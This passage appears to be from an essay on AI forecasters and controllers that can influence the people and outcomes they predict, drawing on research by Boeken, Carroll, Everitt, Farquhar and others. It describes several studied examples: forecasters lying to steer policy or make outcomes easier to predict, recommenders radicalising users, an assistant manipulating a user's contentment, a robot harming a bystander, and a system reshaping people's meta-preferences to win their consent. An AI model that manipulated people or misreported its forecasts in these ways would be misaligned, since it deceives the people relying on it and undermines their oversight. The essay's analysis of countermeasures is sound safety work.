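A less drastic remedy is to forecast what would happen under each available policy and leave the choice of policy to someone else. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with an epidemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast leads to distancing, which prevents the infections, and a low one lets them happen, so no single forecast comes true. But the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do.

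This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision, but it still leaves the forecaster with a reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster who finds one road hard to predict. The forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam there, which sends everyone down a road that is easier to predict, and then forecasts the traffic on that road correctly. Since everyone avoids the first road, nobody finds out that its forecast was false.

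A forecaster can also reduce its error by misreporting a forecast to change which policy is chosen. Suppose a ministry will pick whichever of policies A and B has the higher forecast consumption. An honest forecaster reports 11 for A and 10 for B, the ministry picks A, and the expected squared error is 4. If the forecaster reports 9.5 for A instead, the ministry picks B and the error is zero.

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this incentive:

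- The ministry can choose at random, giving every policy some chance. If it picks A only 1% of the time, it multiplies the score by 100 when it does. Each policy then counts equally towards the expected score, so steering gains nothing. But Hudson doubts that people can commit to sometimes choosing a policy they think is bad.
- The ministry can reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that it never pays to get a worse policy chosen. This requires the ministry to put a value on every outcome.
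- It can score only the forecaster's own error, by subtracting an estimate of the part of the squared error that comes from randomness. By this measure the coin's stable model beats its optimal one. Boeken and colleagues proved that this works, but the estimate needs at least two outcomes for every policy in use, collected under the same forecast.

Hudson's own solution is to make two forecasters compete by giving each its own score minus the other's. Suppose both forecast 9.5 for A, so the ministry picks B and both score zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 11, and the ministry acts on the more favourable forecast for each policy, it picks A. The honest forecaster's expected error is then 4 and the other's is 6.25, so the honest one gets the higher score. Neither gains from making the outcome more predictable, because that would help the other just as much. Hudson proved that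 in every equilibrium the ministry ends up with the policy it prefers. In toy-environment experiments, training on this competitive score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

Competition is the most attractive of these ideas because it needs neither random policy nor a full statement of what is good. But the main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two copies of one AI model would probably make the same mistakes, so neither could gain by correcting the other. And if the ministry prefers whichever policy gives the highest measured satisfaction, even honest forecasts will lead it to choose B.

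### Whose preferences should count?

Somebody therefore has to choose a standard for judging the results. The table applies four standards to A and B. We assume that people's hopes would have drifted down to 11 without either policy, and that people would settle on 10 if they thought carefully.

| Hopes used as the standard | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have under each policy | −1 | 1 |
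| Those they started with (12) | −1 | −2 |
| Those they would have had anyway (11) | 0 | −1 |
| Those they would have on reflection (10) | 1 | 0 |

B scores higher only on the first standard, because only that standard changes with the policy. Against any fixed level of hopes, including the 9 that people hope for under B, A scores one point higher. People whose hopes the campaign has lowered would still rather consume 11 than 10. So choosing by the satisfaction measure leads to B, which people would reject both before and after the campaign lowered their hopes.

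Real choices are often harder. Suppose that B also shortens the working week. People see no value in this at first, but once they are used to it, they value it as much as three units of consumption. By their original preferences, A is worth 11 and B is worth 10. Their new preferences raise B to 13 and leave A at 11, so the better choice depends on which preferences count.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI system that can move its own target. They found that each one either sometimes rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

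A recommender that maximises clicks is optimising for the user's **preferences at the time**. In one of the paper's examples, showing Bob conspiracy theories counts as −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, because he has become a conspiracy theorist. Influencing him is therefore the better choice if the system plans for three or more showings. A shorter horizon would prevent this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

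A controller could aim to satisfy people's final preferences, since people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. But if only the last judgement counts, the system can ignore every objection along the way. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her does, so she ends up content but eating badly.

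**Initial preferences.** Under this standard, the assistant would have to follow Alice's first request. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Asking him again later may not help, because the system has kept him in a state where he gives the same answer. The standard can also still give the system a reason to change people. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he were miserable.

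The system could serve people's counterfactual preferences, meaning those they would have developed without it. This lets people grow up or change their minds. The objection is that people's tastes don't always improve when left alone. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful because it helps people change in ways they wouldn't have managed by themselves.

A controller could aim at people's **reflective preferences**, meaning what they would want with better information and more thought. This is the most appealing standard in principle, but nobody can observe these preferences, so somebody has to decide what they are. A controller that decides this for itself can justify B by asserting that wiser people would hope for less.

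Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious test, which accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have. In the example with the shorter week, both A and B pass, so the test can't be used to choose between them. If B also reduced people's consumption by half a unit, it would fail, even though people who had tried it would value it at 12.5 and A at 11.

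A better formula probably won't settle what the controller should aim at. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind Bob's example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can make the same influence seem welcome. They take some comfort that people regularly help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Taking influence out of the goal

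Designers could instead try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing people, without deciding which changes are good. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues say a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something, such as a user's opinions, when its decisions can affect that thing and thereby affect its reward. They suggest making the reward independent of any change in the user's opinions. A separate model of the user's original opinions predicts which posts that user would click on, and the recommender is rewarded based on those predictions instead of actual clicks, so it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. In the first example, this amounts to scoring every policy against hopes of 12, which favours A.

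The prediction model has to predict what the original user would click on, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on each post shown by itself. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly train such models on past users' clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommended content. A model trained this way can bring the incentive back. An earlier version of the proposal, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), also warns that an incentive to control one thing can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

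Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are one example. The system then maximises

reward(action a, with the delicate part as it would be under a default action)

so that it gets credit for everything an action achieves except what it achieves by way of the delicate part.

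They illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route, because it starts each calculation from the current situation.

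Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The method removes the incentive to change readers, but their preferences still drifted because even random recommendations change these simulated readers somewhat.

A path-specific objective also doesn't protect people from harmful side effects. Suppose policy A raises consumption to 11, but people get used to the higher standard and begin to hope for 14. Their satisfaction falls from −2 to −3. A path-specific controller still scores A at −1 and adopts it, because the score does not count the change in hopes. Experiments also can't generally identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how people would have changed under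 the default.

### Which changes are welcome?

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that all of these methods ignore what people think about having their preferences changed. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would benefit him, but one that served only his original tastes would never do so.

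Ashton and Franklin argue that learning people's meta-preferences is the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. They also think people care how they change. Most are happy to change through learning or experience, but much less happy to change because somebody else arranged it.

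They admit that a recommender could get around this by changing people's meta-preferences instead. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but how easily a system could change them is an open question. This is a serious gap, because a system that can shape what people want to want can get their consent to almost anything.

What people would say about a change is therefore important evidence, but it shouldn't be the only evidence. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts on that incentive systematically, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. The third is especially useful for judging policy B. A government might lower people's hopes by publishing an accurate account of what the economy can produce, or by hiding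 how well people live elsewhere. Both could bring hopes down to 9 and give the same satisfaction score, but people can check and dispute a published account, while they can't consent to influence that is hidden from them.

The list doesn't settle every case. Carroll and colleagues note that making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change a default. Many people would call that a good result, although the default bypasses registrants' deliberation.

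### From one user to an economy

These methods mostly assume a single user who could have been left alone, but an economy has no such user. Leaving interest rates unchanged is also a policy, and as Leeper and Zha's measure shows, it can be a large departure from what people expect. A controller can use its previous policy rule as the default, but any flaws in that rule then carry over to every method in this section that compares policies with a default.

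Path-specific objectives fail when changing what people expect is the purpose of the policy. Central banks, for example, try to *anchor* inflation expectations, which means getting people to go on expecting inflation near the target even when prices jump for a while. Suppose designers treat expectations as delicate and tell the controller to ignore any benefit that comes through them. In Kydland and Prescott's example, if people expect 5% inflation, the controller will then keep inflation at 5%, which is the outcome that commitment was meant to avoid. Bringing expectations down to zero would halve its loss, but its objective doesn't count that benefit.

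Expectations, unlike tastes, can be true or false, and a rule for controllers can use that difference. If a central bank persuades people that inflation will be zero and then delivers zero, it has changed their expectations to correct ones. If it delivers 2.5% instead, it lowers unemployment only because people are wrong. The city's false traffic announcement in the first section worked in the same way. A reasonable rule is that a controller may move expectations towards what it will make true, but may not count any gain that depends on people being mistaken.

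This rule permits anchoring and forbids surprise inflation. It doesn't choose between several expectations that would each come true if people held them, as in a bank run, so the controller still needs a goal that ranks the outcomes. The rule also doesn't cover hopes and tastes, which can't be false. In practice, these are hard to separate from expectations. People may hope for 12 because they like consuming, or because a politician once told them to expect it, and only the second group can learn from accurate information that they were mistaken.

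Conditional forecasts only partly work for a central bank. A forecast of what happens at each interest rate is safe from performativity if it affects the economy solely through the rate the bank chooses. But once the public reads it, the forecast also affects spending and wages directly. Keeping forecasts secret would prevent this, but the bank would lose the openness that makes its promises credible. Another option is to have forecasters compete. Rivals forecasting the same national economy face the same shocks, so the controller can compare them without estimating how much of their error was bad luck. But if the public reacts to the forecasts, a forecaster might gain by making its own forecast come true at its rival's expense.

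Meta-preferences are even harder to apply to a whole economy because, unlike a viewer who can decline a recommendation, nobody can opt out of the national interest rate, and millions of people will disagree about which changes they would welcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think their model could extend to a society whose shared preferences change, but they leave this for later work. Their cautious test would be almost unusable if a policy had to be acceptable under every citizen's possible preferences, because nearly every tax change makes somebody worse off.

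A country can come closest to consent by agreeing on the goal beforehand, as when a legislature sets an inflation target. For A and B, the legislature could tell the controller to raise consumption, which it can't do by lowering people's hopes. The legislature would also have to list whatever else matters, such as free time, and revise the list as people's views changed. If consumption were the only goal, the controller would never choose the shorter working week, however much people would have come to value it. The legislature could try the shorter week in one region and ask people who had lived both ways. It would need to keep the controller away from the survey and from any campaign about the trial, because a controller that can influence the answers can still choose its own target.
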